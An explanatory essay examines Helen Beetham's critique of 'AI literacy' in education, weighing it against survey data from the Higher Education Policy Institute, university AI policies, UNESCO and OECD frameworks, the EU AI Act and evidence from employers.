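# Helen Beetham's critique of "AI literacy" as the education sector's response to generative AI

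## Who Helen Beetham is, and what "AI literacy" means in education

Helen Beetham is a British researcher and consultant in digital education. Since 2023 she has criticised "AI literacy", the term universities, governments and technology companies use for the knowledge and skills needed to understand, evaluate and use artificial intelligence. The term spread through education after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and it mostly concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or other media from patterns in large datasets. Beetham argues that AI literacy programmes treat the arrival of these systems as settled and leave individual students and teachers to deal with the harms. She makes this argument mainly in *Imperfect Offerings*, her Substack newsletter.

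Beetham studied AI in the 1980s and has worked in education technology since the 1990s, she told Vidal in *AI Can Fail You*, an interview on an education technology company's website. Much of her work has been for Jisc, which provides digital services and advice to UK universities and colleges. The biography in the University of Oxford's *Guest speaker* notice, for a keynote she gave in 2024, credits her with a leading role in Jisc programmes since 2004. It also lists work for the EU, UNICEF and UNESCO, whose AI frameworks she now objects to.

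Beetham researches digital literacy. According to her Policy Review TV speaker profile, she was principal investigator of a 2009 project called "Learning Literacies for a Digital Age". Her later work is on critical digital literacy, which means the ability to use digital systems and to question who builds and owns them, whom they serve and whom they harm. Her University of Manchester profile lists a chapter from May 2026 on student writing "in a time of synthetic text".

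### The framework she wrote herself

The best-known product of her years with Jisc is its digital capabilities framework, which is a competency framework, like the documents she now criticises. A competency framework is a published list of skills that an organisation expects individuals to acquire. It divides a broad ability, such as competence with digital technology, into named parts and describes what a person can do at basic and more advanced levels. The organisation then ties those descriptions to its activities, usually a training course, a staff review or a test.

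Jisc's *Digital capabilities* (2015) shows the method. Its six elements run from basic proficiency with devices and software, through information and data literacy, to digital identity and wellbeing. Under data literacy, the basic entry covers using data in spreadsheets and keeping it secure; "at higher levels" a person can run queries and interpret the results. One person Jisc consulted suggested that human resources departments could use the list when reviewing performance and rewriting job specifications. For students, Jisc's *Example learner profile* (2015) turns the same elements into first-person statements that begin "I use". The current version of the framework, in Jisc's *Individual digital capabilities*, comes with profiles for eleven roles, from researcher to library staff, and an online tool that people use to review their own skills.

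The 2015 document carries no author's name, and more than 40 stakeholders commented on an early draft. But in *Framing digital capabilities for staff*, Beetham presented it to Jisc's readers as the outcome of the project, and Oxford's biography calls it "her" framework.

So she knows from practice what such a list can and can't do. Jisc acknowledged in 2015 that the model "remains focused on individuals", because its main purpose was personal development and reflection, and added that later versions could describe teams and whole organisations. The outputs Beetham presented did include an organisational version. Her objection to AI literacy concerns much the same focus on individuals, but with higher stakes. In a July 2025 episode of the *imperfect offerings podcast* (listed under Beetham), she and Doug Belshaw, who wrote his own digital literacy framework, discussed whether the older frameworks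 were still relevant and whether "AI literacy" was a useful term at all. They disagreed on several points and offered no simple answer.

### What the term covers

Definitions of AI literacy vary a good deal, even within the UK, as three examples show. One comes from the Russell Group's *Principles on the use of generative AI tools in education* (2023), a joint statement by 24 research-intensive universities. The other two come from publications by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) make a recommendation in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, and Borthwick sets out principles in the essay collection *AI and the Future of Universities* (2025).

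| Source | What AI literacy consists of | Whose literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Russell Group | Understanding the opportunities, limits and ethical problems of generative AI; the skills to use it appropriately in study and work | Students and staff |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | A core of critical evaluation, ethical awareness and responsible use, with subject-specific applications taught alongside it | Students, with training for staff |
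| HEPI (Borthwick) | Knowing how language models work; creating training together; explaining AI's role in learning outcomes; modelling responsible use; discussing effects on society; keeping up with change | Staff and students |

Part of Borthwick's list applies to teachers rather than students, such as explaining learning outcomes. The Russell Group begins with understanding AI and moves to using it within a page. Employers seem to mean something narrower than either. Robertson's *Preparing students for the world of work means embracing an AI-positive culture* cites a survey of business leaders in which the most sought-after skills were understanding basic concepts, writing prompts and spotting tasks that AI could do. A reader commented under the article that the term was so vague "it could mean anything".

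Some institutions add the word "critical", as the Open University did in the title of its 2025 framework. Students may not notice such distinctions. Stephenson and Armstrong asked undergraduates separately whether teaching staff had helped them with AI "literacy" and with AI skills for their careers, and the answers matched within the margin of error. Students therefore can't tell from the phrase "AI literacy" alone whether a university might be offering an hour on prompting or a seminar on the low-paid workers who label training data, whose exploitation the Russell Group lists as an ethical issue.

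### Who promotes it

Among universities, the Russell Group's statement of 3 July 2023 is the text Beetham has examined most closely. Its members undertake to:

1. help students and staff become AI-literate;
2. equip staff to guide students in effective and appropriate use of generative AI;
3. adapt teaching and assessment to include ethical use, and support equal access;
4. uphold academic rigour and integrity;
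5. share good practice as the technology develops.

The group's page still shows the original date, and the University of Bristol's *Our Commitment to the Russell Group Principles* repeats its wording. Practice has changed faster than the text. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 39% of students at Russell Group universities felt their institution encouraged them to use AI, up from 26% a year earlier.

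International bodies have concentrated on schools and produced full competency frameworks. UNESCO launched two in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. Miao and Shiohira's *AI Competency Framework for Students* sets out 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Pupils progress in each area from understanding to applying to creating. The purpose is to help countries teach both the potential and the risks of AI, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*.

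The European Commission and the OECD, which runs the PISA tests, published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. More than 2,000 people in over 100 countries commented on the draft, according to the OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). CodeAI, formerly Code.org, supported the work. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The framework also covers privacy, intellectual property and environmental sustainability throughout, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework*.

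KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) reports that the new framework feeds into PISA's first assessment of "Media & AI Literacy", in 2029. PISA compares the performance of 15-year-olds across countries, and governments pay close attention to the rankings, so schools that might have ignored a voluntary framework will have a reason to teach to it.

Companies promote AI literacy too, and some of them sell the products that people use after the training. OpenAI (2026) announced on 16 May a partnership with the government of Malta under which citizens take a course written by the University of Malta and then receive a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. The course covers the technology, its limits, and responsible use at home and at work. In the announcement, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, praised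 the scheme as one that "will speed AI adoption". Microsoft benefits too, since participants may choose its Copilot instead, according to Thian in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*.

By early November 2026, about 50,000 people had applied for the course and about 32,000 had finished it, in a country of a little over half a million people. Those figures come from Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*, a news report mainly about the government's refusal to publish its agreement with OpenAI. The minister responsible said the contents were commercially sensitive and offered to show them in confidence to the opposition MP who had asked, so the price, if there was one, is not public. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, also offers courses, which it calls "AI fluency".

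### The case for teaching it

Promoters of AI literacy have a serious argument that begins with what students already do. HEPI's annual surveys are the main British evidence. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), the polling company Savanta questioned 1,041 full-time undergraduates in December 2024. Stephenson and Armstrong repeated the survey a year later with 1,054. Both surveys have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

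| | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in at least one way | 92% | 95% |
| Use generative AI for assessed work | 88% | 94% |
| Consider AI skills essential in today's world | 67% | 68% |
| Had used AI at school | 45% | 51% |

The year before, only 53% had used generative AI for assessed work. On these numbers, students at a university that declines to teach the subject will still use AI, with habits they have worked out on their own. On HEPI's website, Stephenson and Armstrong treat student use as a settled fact and ask instead "how well they use it".

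"95% of students use AI" describes a very wide range of behaviour. The survey counts automatic captions on YouTube and Google Translate as "using AI". Its category of "assessed work" includes asking a chatbot to explain a concept, which 61% had done, while 12% had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment, up from 3% two years earlier. Kortext, a company that sells AI study products to universities, sponsors the surveys, and the questionnaire lists Kortext as an example of a tool for summarising textbooks. Neither the broad definitions nor the sponsorship makes the trend doubtful.

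Robertson, interim director of Queen Mary University of London's teaching academy, cites a survey of 500 American and British business leaders in which over two-thirds considered AI literacy essential for day-to-day work. He compares this with Freeman's finding that only 36% of students had received AI training from their institution, and sees a significant risk in the gap. He also presents Freeman's 67% as a figure about success in the workplace, although HEPI reported it as a view about "today's world" in general. By December 2025, 48% of students felt that teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers, but this can't be read as progress from Freeman's 36% because the questions were different.

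Fairness is probably the hardest point for a critic to dismiss. If universities leave students to teach themselves, the most advantaged are likely to do it best. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59% of students from households whose main earner was in the higher social grades used AI to generate text, against 51% of those whose main earner did manual work or was unemployed. Men were 12 percentage points more likely than women to have used AI at school. A third of all students had not used it there, and Stephenson and Armstrong want universities to offer every new student a structured introduction so that these students don't start behind. Their data are weaker on why the gaps exist. They point out that ChatGPT has a free version, so cost can't be the whole explanation, and a student who never used AI at school may well have used it at home.

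Using AI without being taught how can also go badly. The 2026 report describes an experiment in which medical students worked through virtual patient cases in four groups: with the cases alone, with feedback from lecturers, with an AI diagnostic tool, or with both the tool and feedback. The group with both did best. The students who had the AI tool but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident. Rakesh Patel, one of the researchers, concluded that AI helps only with the right training, at the right time and under strong governance. The result also suggests that the students needed a teacher's attention, which costs more than a course in AI.

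Charlotte Armstrong concluded from the 2026 survey that AI skills "cannot be treated as optional". Beetham accepts much of the premise. When she reviewed the Russell Group's principles in July 2023, she already thought that student use might be close to universal. In *AI literacy and Schrödinger's ethics*, she declared herself firmly in favour of critical digital literacy, the subject she researches and the reason she started the newsletter. She objects to universities and governments using AI literacy as a substitute for protections and decisions that no individual can supply, arguing that "knowledge is not empowerment without the power to act".

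## How AI literacy shifts responsibility onto students and teachers

Beetham wrote *AI literacy and Schrödinger's ethics* in July 2023, the week the Russell Group published its five principles on generative AI. She thought universities needed a collective response on cheating and supported letting teaching staff and students make their own decisions. But she objected that the Russell Group gave them too little to base those decisions on.

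### The argument of the 2023 review

Her reasoning runs in five steps:

1. The Russell Group lists known harms, including risks to privacy and intellectual property, biased or inaccurate answers, and the exploitation of workers who label training data.
2. It doesn't explain how knowing about these harms should affect anyone's use of the tools.
3. It relies on the word "ethical" throughout and never defines it.
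4. The "AI literate" individual must therefore decide when a harm is serious enough to make a use unethical or inappropriate.
5. If that person decides wrongly, they face the consequences, which for a student accused of misconduct can be life-changing.

The Russell Group's text matches Beetham's description. The group commits its members to ethical use in the opening sentence and again in the third principle, but doesn't define "ethical" in either place. Beetham complains that the word has to cover both staff who use AI to write assessments and students who refrain from using it to answer them.

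After warning that chatbots draw on poor sources and misread instructions, the Russell Group concludes that accountability for accuracy "lies with the user". This supports Beetham's argument more directly than anything she quotes. Academics would find it unremarkable, since authors answer for what they submit, but it is the only point in the list of harms where the Russell Group says who is accountable.

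Beetham's title refers to Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks inside. She draws it from another clause, where the Russell Group warns that "ethics codes exist" but that some AI tools may not incorporate them, and that users may find this hard to check. The Russell Group doesn't say whose codes it means. Beetham infers that they are the AI industry's own, which is plausible because only the company that makes a chatbot could build a code into it. She asks what such a code would say, whether it would agree with a university's ethics, and who would answer for a breach. A student has no way to check whether a chatbot incorporates one.

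### Who backs the person who decides

Beetham proposes a test for any principle: whether it is clear what you should do, and "who has your back when you do it". The second half picks up her point that knowledge needs the power to act, and she adds that people need "resources to act with" too. A lecturer may understand perfectly well how a chatbot handles student data and still have no say over whether the university buys it. Beetham also discussed the conditions for agency in a December 2023 keynote, *Whose ethics? Whose AI?*

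Beetham's example of missing support is Proctorio, a US company whose software monitors students during online exams. She writes that critics of its use "were sued by the platform provider". Proctorio sued one such critic, Ian Linkletter, a remote learning specialist at the University of British Columbia. The digital-rights group EFF reported that the company claimed he had infringed its copyright by linking to publicly viewable videos.

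The case lasted about five years. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education technology, reports that Proctorio submitted a consent order to dismiss the entire lawsuit. An injunction remains, though Linkletter says he can still link to public videos and criticise the company. He put the cost at "my life savings ten times over". Donors and a staff association at his university paid for his defence when he no longer could.

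Erik Johnson, an undergraduate at Miami University in Ohio, sued Proctorio after it used copyright takedown notices to remove tweets in which he had criticised its software. EFF, which represented him, called the settlement a victory for fair use. Proctorio's *Legal Update* describes the same outcome as Johnson withdrawing his lawsuit.

Beetham's use of the plural therefore overstates the record, and she stretches the example by presenting exam monitoring as a use of generative AI. Linkletter's case still fits her test closely, because he knew enough to object, did so in public, and then needed other people's money to defend himself.

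### A student, a reading and a chatbot

Suppose a student has studied the Russell Group's list of harms. She has to read a forty-page article before a seminar and is considering asking a chatbot to summarise it.

| What she knows | What the principles settle | What she still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The summary may be wrong | She answers for any error she carries into her own work | How much of the article to read in order to check |
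| Uploading text carries intellectual property risks | Nothing beyond the warning | Whether she may upload the publisher's PDF |
| The answer may contain bias | Nothing beyond the warning | How to spot bias in a summary of something she hasn't read |
| Developers may have used low-paid data labellers | That this is an ethical issue | Whether it is a reason to avoid the chatbot |
| Her university has rules on misconduct | She must follow them and acknowledge AI use "where necessary" | Whether a summary she used only for preparation needs acknowledging |

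Beetham looked for answers on universities' websites in 2023 and found mixed results. Some had little more than placeholder text. Nottingham suggested that students might use AI to research a topic or plan an essay. Birkbeck, which she wrongly counts as a Russell Group university, listed summarising complex materials as a possibly legitimate use. A student would learn there that she was probably safe from a misconduct charge, but nothing about whether the pay of data labellers should matter to her. Beetham thought Edinburgh's policy was exemplary because it connected the technology's harms and limits to the university's rules on using it.

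A student can't treat generative AI as a purely private choice, like buying cheap clothes or eating meat, because the Russell Group has also promised to incorporate it into teaching and assessment. Few students would want their university to make those everyday choices for them, but with generative AI the university has influence that a student lacks. A supplier won't notice if one student stops using its product, whereas a university can ask how the supplier pays data labellers before signing a contract.

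### What the Russell Group offers in reply

The Russell Group does offer students some help. Universities will encourage departments to apply the general rules in their own context, drawing on guidance from subject associations. Staff and students should talk regularly about which uses are appropriate, and students should be able to ask about specific cases "without fear of penalisation". Universities will also keep evaluating their policies, including for fairness and ethical implications.

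Departmental guidance sensibly answers part of Beetham's test. A law tutor and a fine art tutor have different reasons to worry about an AI-generated summary, and a single rule for 24 universities would probably serve both badly. If her tutor has time to reply, the student may know by the end of the day whether the summary is acceptable.

The Russell Group's offer of support protects a student who asks a question in advance, but doesn't extend to one who makes an honest mistake afterwards. It also moves much of the work to teaching staff, and Beetham already thought the responsibility fell on them "with a heavy load". A lecturer who can't inspect a chatbot's training data can't judge much better than the student how the company made the chatbot.

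### What university policies do in practice

By 2026 universities had had almost three years to fill in the details. In *What UK university AI policies actually do* (HEPI Policy Note 71), Illingworth (2026) of Edinburgh Napier University describes searching for the AI policies of 163 UK degree-awarding institutions on 16 February 2026. He used an AI coding agent to collect the texts and found 96 that anyone could read without logging in. He found no accessible policy for the other 67 (41%), although enrolled students may be able to see one on an internal site.

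He first counted how often the policies used 34 terms associated with detection, such as "misconduct" and "penalty", and 43 associated with education, such as "critical thinking" and "literacy". The policies looked encouraging on this measure, because 83 of the 96 used mainly educational language, nine were balanced, and four leaned towards detection.

He then read 19 policies in full and coded them paragraph by paragraph. He judged that eight focused on detection and four more used educational language to mask a focus on compliance. He considered two balanced and five genuinely educational.

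The two methods can disagree. The word count classed Loughborough's policy as educational, but Illingworth calls its four steps "an evidence-retention protocol for potential misconduct investigations". Students are told to save the AI's outputs, write an acknowledgement, describe how they used the tool and reference it. Liverpool warns that a student who refuses to declare how they used AI may be trying to hide that the work isn't theirs. None of the 19 policies states that the university trusts its students.

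University policies on AI use are good evidence for Beetham's claim that individuals bear the consequences of a wrong decision. Students must document what they did and may have to defend it, but Illingworth found no matching requirement for universities to be open about how they detect AI use. Some policies list AI use in the same penalty tables as essay mills, and in some cases a university can revoke a degree after graduation.

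Illingworth chose the 19 policies for their variety, so eight out of 19 is not a reliable estimate of the national rate. He was also the only coder, and his categories involve judgement. For example, saved drafts can incriminate a student, but they can also clear one whom a lecturer has wrongly accused, and Illingworth himself says that a student who keeps them is "building a defence file".

He says little about whether universities connect the harms of AI to decisions about using it, which was Beetham's central complaint, but a few of his examples are relevant. Before listing permitted uses, Canterbury Christ Church University asks students to consider whether they need generative AI for a task. Durham's policy runs to more than 9,000 words and discusses environmental damage, labour exploitation and copyright. Durham doesn't use misconduct procedures for behaviour that is merely "unwise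 or unethical". Under its policy, teachers should respect a student's decision about AI and "should not demand that you use AI tools".

That policy would give written protection to a student who declined to use the chatbot because of the data labellers, which is close to what Beetham asked for in 2023. However, according to an endnote in Illingworth's study, the policy covers only Durham's Common Awards, a partnership with the Church of England and theological colleges. Durham keeps its other AI guidance on an internal site.

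Declaring AI use may also burden some students more than others. In *From compliance to critical AI literacy*, a response on HEPI's website, Hauck argues that the burden is heaviest for disabled students who rely on AI for access, students working in an additional language, and those whose visas make any accusation more dangerous. Hauck offers no figures, but the visa case is easy to follow, because a student who may have to leave the country has more to lose from the same mistake.

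### The extension to UNESCO

In May 2025, Beetham took the argument beyond British universities in *How the right to education is undermined by AI*, a response to UNESCO's call for contributions on AI and the future of education. She calls UNESCO's competency frameworks for students and teachers "worthy aspirations", but writes that people can achieve them only with AI systems that are safe, reliable and free of exploitation. She argues that by describing the aims as individual competences, UNESCO puts "an unfair burden of responsibility onto educators and learners" and absolves the companies that released the technology.

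This charge is harder to answer than the one she made in 2023. The Russell Group could meet many of her complaints by writing clearer guidance and protecting people who follow it, but no guidance would let a schoolteacher repair a biased model or change how a company obtained its training data. Beetham makes a related criticism of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. She finds its principles admirable, but says that no member state has adopted them into law, and that unenforceable principles worsen harms by making them seem under control.

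However, Beetham is too quick to conclude that placing responsibility on students and teachers relieves companies of it. Drivers have to pass a test, but governments still hold car makers to safety standards. A list of competences relieves companies of responsibility only if governments treat it as a substitute for regulation, and UNESCO can't regulate AI companies itself. The important question is whether the law also places duties on companies and institutions, and the European Union has gone further than most in trying to do that.

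### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law, adopted on 13 June 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689 and listed as in force on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. Beetham described the Act incorrectly in her 2023 review, writing that the EU had finalised it that year, that lawmakers had removed or weakened the draft's protections for education, and that the whole Act had become voluntary for organisations.

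The protections for education survived too. Annex III of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes four uses of AI in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gains admission or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes;
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight. The category for tests covers software like Proctorio's. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a guide to these rules, gives exam monitoring by facial recognition and keystroke analysis as an example. The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

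Beetham's fear that the EU would weaken the rules now looks better founded. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

The same regulation softened Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, and they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly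 for smaller enterprises.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed replacing the duty with a general instruction to governments and itself to encourage AI literacy, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal.

As a result, the legal duty on AI literacy still rests with the companies that develop AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers), which can include universities. The Commission and national governments must support them. Article 4 does not require students or teachers to become AI-literate. The EU has made AI literacy something an employer owes its staff, which counts against the idea that it always moves responsibility from organisations to individuals.

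The Act offers students less. Its definition of AI literacy includes people affected by AI systems, but Article 4 requires training only for staff and others who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf, which a student writing an essay normally doesn't do. The timing also gives Beetham some support, because the literacy duty already applies, while suppliers of high-risk grading and exam-monitoring software have until December 2027 to meet the new requirements.

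The student with the forty-page article would find no answer in the Act even if she were studying in Paris. The high-risk rules cover systems that institutions use to make or shape decisions about students, and the Commission's guidance excludes learning apps that students choose for themselves and that don't lead to a qualification. The Act covers even less in Britain. When an organisation outside the EU uses AI, the Act applies only if the output is used inside the EU, so it doesn't cover most decisions a British university makes about its own students.

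## How the skills agenda makes AI adoption seem inevitable

The Russell Group left students and staff to judge particular uses of AI. Beetham thinks universities have stopped asking whether to adopt generative AI in the first place. We can call this normalisation, because adoption comes to seem so ordinary and inevitable that nobody decides on it. She makes the argument in pieces across several essays and interviews, so putting it in order involves some interpretation.

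### Asking how instead of whether

In *The Nature of Learning with Helen Beetham*, an interview on the Pondering AI podcast, Beetham said that few of the educators she meets are still enthusiastic about AI. Most hold an outlook she calls "AI realism": they believe AI systems will be everywhere in any future they can imagine for their students, particularly at work. The skills agenda, which treats education mainly as preparation for work, is a curriculum based on this outlook. If every graduate job will involve AI, universities can only teach students to use it well.

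Beetham (2024), in *How not to talk about AI in education*, had already asked whether universities that discuss AI in the industry's terms were "failing to examine their claims". Montague-Hellen (2026), in *AI training in the UK*, makes the point more directly about literacy courses. She runs the library at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and reviewed the British government's AI training, which is open to everyone in the country. Technology companies wrote most of it. She found that it teaches people how to use AI and plays down the question "should you?" The government hopes that people will trust AI more if they understand it better, but she thinks understanding often makes people cautious or leads them to reject AI for many purposes.

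AI literacy can include the question of whether to use AI at all. Jeff Strohl, who directs Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, defines it as the judgement to determine "when and how" to use AI tools effectively, and someone with that judgement will sometimes decide not to use them. But this is a choice about a single task. A student can decide not to use AI for an essay while her university signs a three-year contract for it.

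### Investors, universities and the market for AI

In *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education* (2025), Beetham writes that generative AI can't produce a normal profit until people have handed it much of the work of making knowledge. Investors have already spent the money, so they need that change to happen. She argues that in financial speculation, picking the right bet matters less than "your power to make the market" in which it pays off. AI investors depend on other people to make that market, and education leaders who insist on adoption are helping them.

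A university might train its students on a chatbot, redesign courses around it and buy licences. A few years later, staff and students would depend on the product, and their dependence would look like proof that adoption was unavoidable. Beetham says that by this point the objectors "have shut up and gone away". She allows that some leaders may prefer a future with AI, but thinks it far more likely that they have stopped believing in any other.

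She reaches this conclusion by contrasting Bayesian and frequentist probability, but she has the two nearly backwards. Bayesians do assign probabilities to claims being true, whereas frequentists count how often something happens over many trials. The economic argument doesn't depend on this contrast.

OpenAI's free subscriptions in Malta fit Beetham's account well. British universities are a weaker fit because most of their students were already using generative AI for assessed work by the end of 2024, while far fewer had received any training in it. Universities probably add more to the market through contracts and official approval than by bringing in new users.

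Creating a market isn't wrong in itself. Governments that subsidised early solar panels also helped some investors profit, and few environmentalists complain about it. Beetham's argument therefore also needs a reason to think that the product is bad for education, or that leaders have hidden a choice by calling adoption inevitable.

### Errors that checking may not fix

Beetham thinks generative AI is a bad product for reasons beyond its wrong answers. She calls it a mode of production that "captures, devalues and finally exhausts" the ways people make knowledge together. She rejects the idea that it is an interesting new way of making knowledge with some "incidental untruths" attached. AI literacy courses, by contrast, usually treat errors and bias as flaws that a careful user can catch.

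In a university department, people who disagree about a finding can ask each other for reasons, repeat the work and change unfair rules. People also do much of the reasoning behind a chatbot's answer. Data workers rate and rewrite answers, engineers decide which results are acceptable, and users correct the remaining errors. But these people never meet, work on very different terms and can't see what the others have done. Beetham concludes that "the AI stack is not a community", so correcting its errors doesn't make users part of one.

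She also doubts that checking is as simple as it sounds. A student can only check an answer against some other source, she told Vidal, and more and more of those sources contain AI-generated text. The usual questions of media literacy, such as who wrote something and whose interests it serves, don't work on a chatbot's output.

Beetham's objection is too sweeping. A student who asks a chatbot to summarise an article can check the summary against the original and ask whose interests the chatbot's company serves. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether a solution works, whoever or whatever produced it. The objection is more persuasive in subjects such as history or social policy, where readers judge a claim partly by who makes it and how they reached it.

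### The case against "AI-ready" graduates

Beetham, in *After Expertise*, an essay for the *Berliner Gazette*, applies this view of AI to graduate work. She argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, turn expert practice into data work. Her account has roughly five stages:

1. Developers train models on text that experts wrote.
2. Data workers, some of them graduates, rank the models' answers and write better ones, usually for poor pay and with little security.
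3. Developers pass part of this cost on to customers, who must make themselves "AI ready" by putting their own expertise into a form the system can use.
4. Professionals do more routine data work, and their jobs become less rewarding and worse paid.
5. More of the value goes to the owners of the systems, and employers need fewer experts.

In a law firm, for example, solicitors would label years of their own advice so that a chatbot could retrieve it, and trainees would check the chatbot's drafts instead of learning to write their own. A university that trains "AI-ready" graduates would then be preparing them for the fourth stage.

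Beetham also argues that only experts can use AI well, which seems to contradict the idea that AI makes expertise less valuable. She described this "expertise paradox" to Pondering AI. An expert can see where the shortcuts are, notice what has gone wrong and think of new uses. A beginner can do none of this, and taking the shortcut removes the practice that would have made them an expert. Both claims can be true if a few experts remain valuable while most people lose the chance to become one. Beetham predicts this outcome, writing in her 2025 essay that "it is mass expertise that is under threat".

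Beetham wants universities to organise the curriculum around human problems instead. At the end of her essay *Luckily, we love tedious work*, quoted by Belshaw in *AI and bullshit jobs*, she argues that tackling climate change, inequality and the crisis of care will take all the graduate labour available. She compares ChatGPT's abilities to what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", jobs that don't need doing, and offers the slogan "If AI can 'do' your job, you deserve a better job."

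Someone who has just lost a job may deserve a better one but not find it. Generative AI is strongest at reading, synthesising and communicating information, according to ISE's *How exposed are graduate jobs to AI*, which describes an index of how far generative AI could affect work in the UK. Many useful jobs involve a lot of this work, including many in climate policy. The choice Beetham presents between a curriculum "for AI" and one for human problems is also less stark than she suggests. She told Pondering AI that researchers in the sciences and digital humanities use related techniques to good effect.

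### What employers want, and what training does

In the same interview, Beetham said she wasn't seeing the supposed demand from industry for AI-ready graduates. She said some businesses now recruit through days of teamwork without AI, because otherwise the applicants with the most expensive AI subscriptions come top.

Survey evidence, however, suggests that employers do want AI skills. Collab365's *More than half of employers struggle to hire graduates with AI skills* reports on a survey of 2,700 people in six countries by Pearson, which sells courses and textbooks, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The survey found that 53% of employers struggled to recruit graduates with the right AI skills, and only 14% of graduates said they used AI proficiently in their work. Both companies have something to sell to people worried by those numbers, but it would be surprising if they had invented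 the demand.

Employers seem to want more than the ability to operate a chatbot. Pearson's *AI Readiness Report 2026* lists communication, collaboration and adaptability alongside technical AI skills. In QS's *When AI takes the first step*, the consultant Andrew Crisp says that employers are looking well beyond AI literacy. Wonkhe's *AI isn't taking graduates' jobs but it will reshape entry level roles* recommends AI literacy for students in every subject, along with judgement and adaptability. Beetham told Pondering AI that businesses would keep valuing critical thinking, so her view is closer to that of employers than her scepticism about demand suggests.

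There is much less evidence that AI training improves graduates' work or pay. *Has AI broken the job market* (Tax Research UK, 2025) cites a survey by Hult, a business school, in which 94% of graduates who had learned AI skills said those skills improved their career prospects. These graduates were judging their own prospects, and those who sought out AI skills may already have been more ambitious. A good test would compare the pay or performance of similar graduates with and without training. The experiment with medical students that HEPI reported comes closer because it had comparison groups, but it tested feedback from lecturers rather than a course in AI.

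The fairness argument for teaching about AI doesn't depend on a pay premium. HEPI's *Educating for the AI economy* (2026) points out that AI is taking over or changing the routine tasks that new graduates in law, finance and consulting used to learn from. If universities don't teach about AI, students with well-connected families will still find out what employers now expect. On the podcast *Pondering AI*, Beetham warned of a different inequality, a two-tier system in which wealthy families pay for skilled teachers and classrooms with little technology, and everyone else gets an app. Both inequalities could happen, and a university could reduce the first by teaching about AI and the second by employing enough teachers.

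AI teaching would still need to come at the right time. In *Are we jumping the gun when it comes to AI literacy?*, Abdelmawgoud (2026) argues that students who learn to use AI before they have a grounding in their subject lack the judgement to use it critically, and suggests introducing it in stages. This responds to Beetham's paradox without abandoning AI literacy.

### Why non-use may need teaching

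Beetham considers the fear of falling behind largely unfounded. In her response to UNESCO, she tells educators that their learners won't be "missing out", because AI is already "compulsively useable" and will only become more so. She argues that learners need to develop "non-use", meaning the ability to think, write and work without AI.

The first half of this is right about prompting. Montague-Hellen observes that most people no longer need complicated prompts, and that companies have a strong incentive to make AI harder to avoid than to use. A 2023 module on prompt templates would be of little use to a student today.

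Avoiding AI takes effort for the same reason. Beetham described a long email exchange with a platform she had used for years, trying to opt out of its new AI features and expecting to fail. A first-year student who wants to write a draft unaided in a word processor full of AI suggestions has a smaller version of that problem.

However, a chatbot's answers can be hard to judge even when the product is easy to use. It will answer a badly framed question fluently, and the user still has to decide whether to believe the answer. That decision depends mostly on knowing the subject, but some knowledge is specific to AI, such as the fact that chatbots can invent academic references. Learners could miss out on that knowledge. They could also miss out on learning how to give AI a long piece of work and check the result, which matters much more now than when Beetham wrote.

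### How much depends on AI being weak

In 2025, Beetham wrote that Meta's Llama had "hit a roadblock", that GPT-4.5 was "underwhelming" and that errors were "actually getting worse". She later told Vidal that generative AI "hasn't kept improving with scale".

AI models have kept improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates them, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

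AI models do less well at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, a task similar to marking essays.

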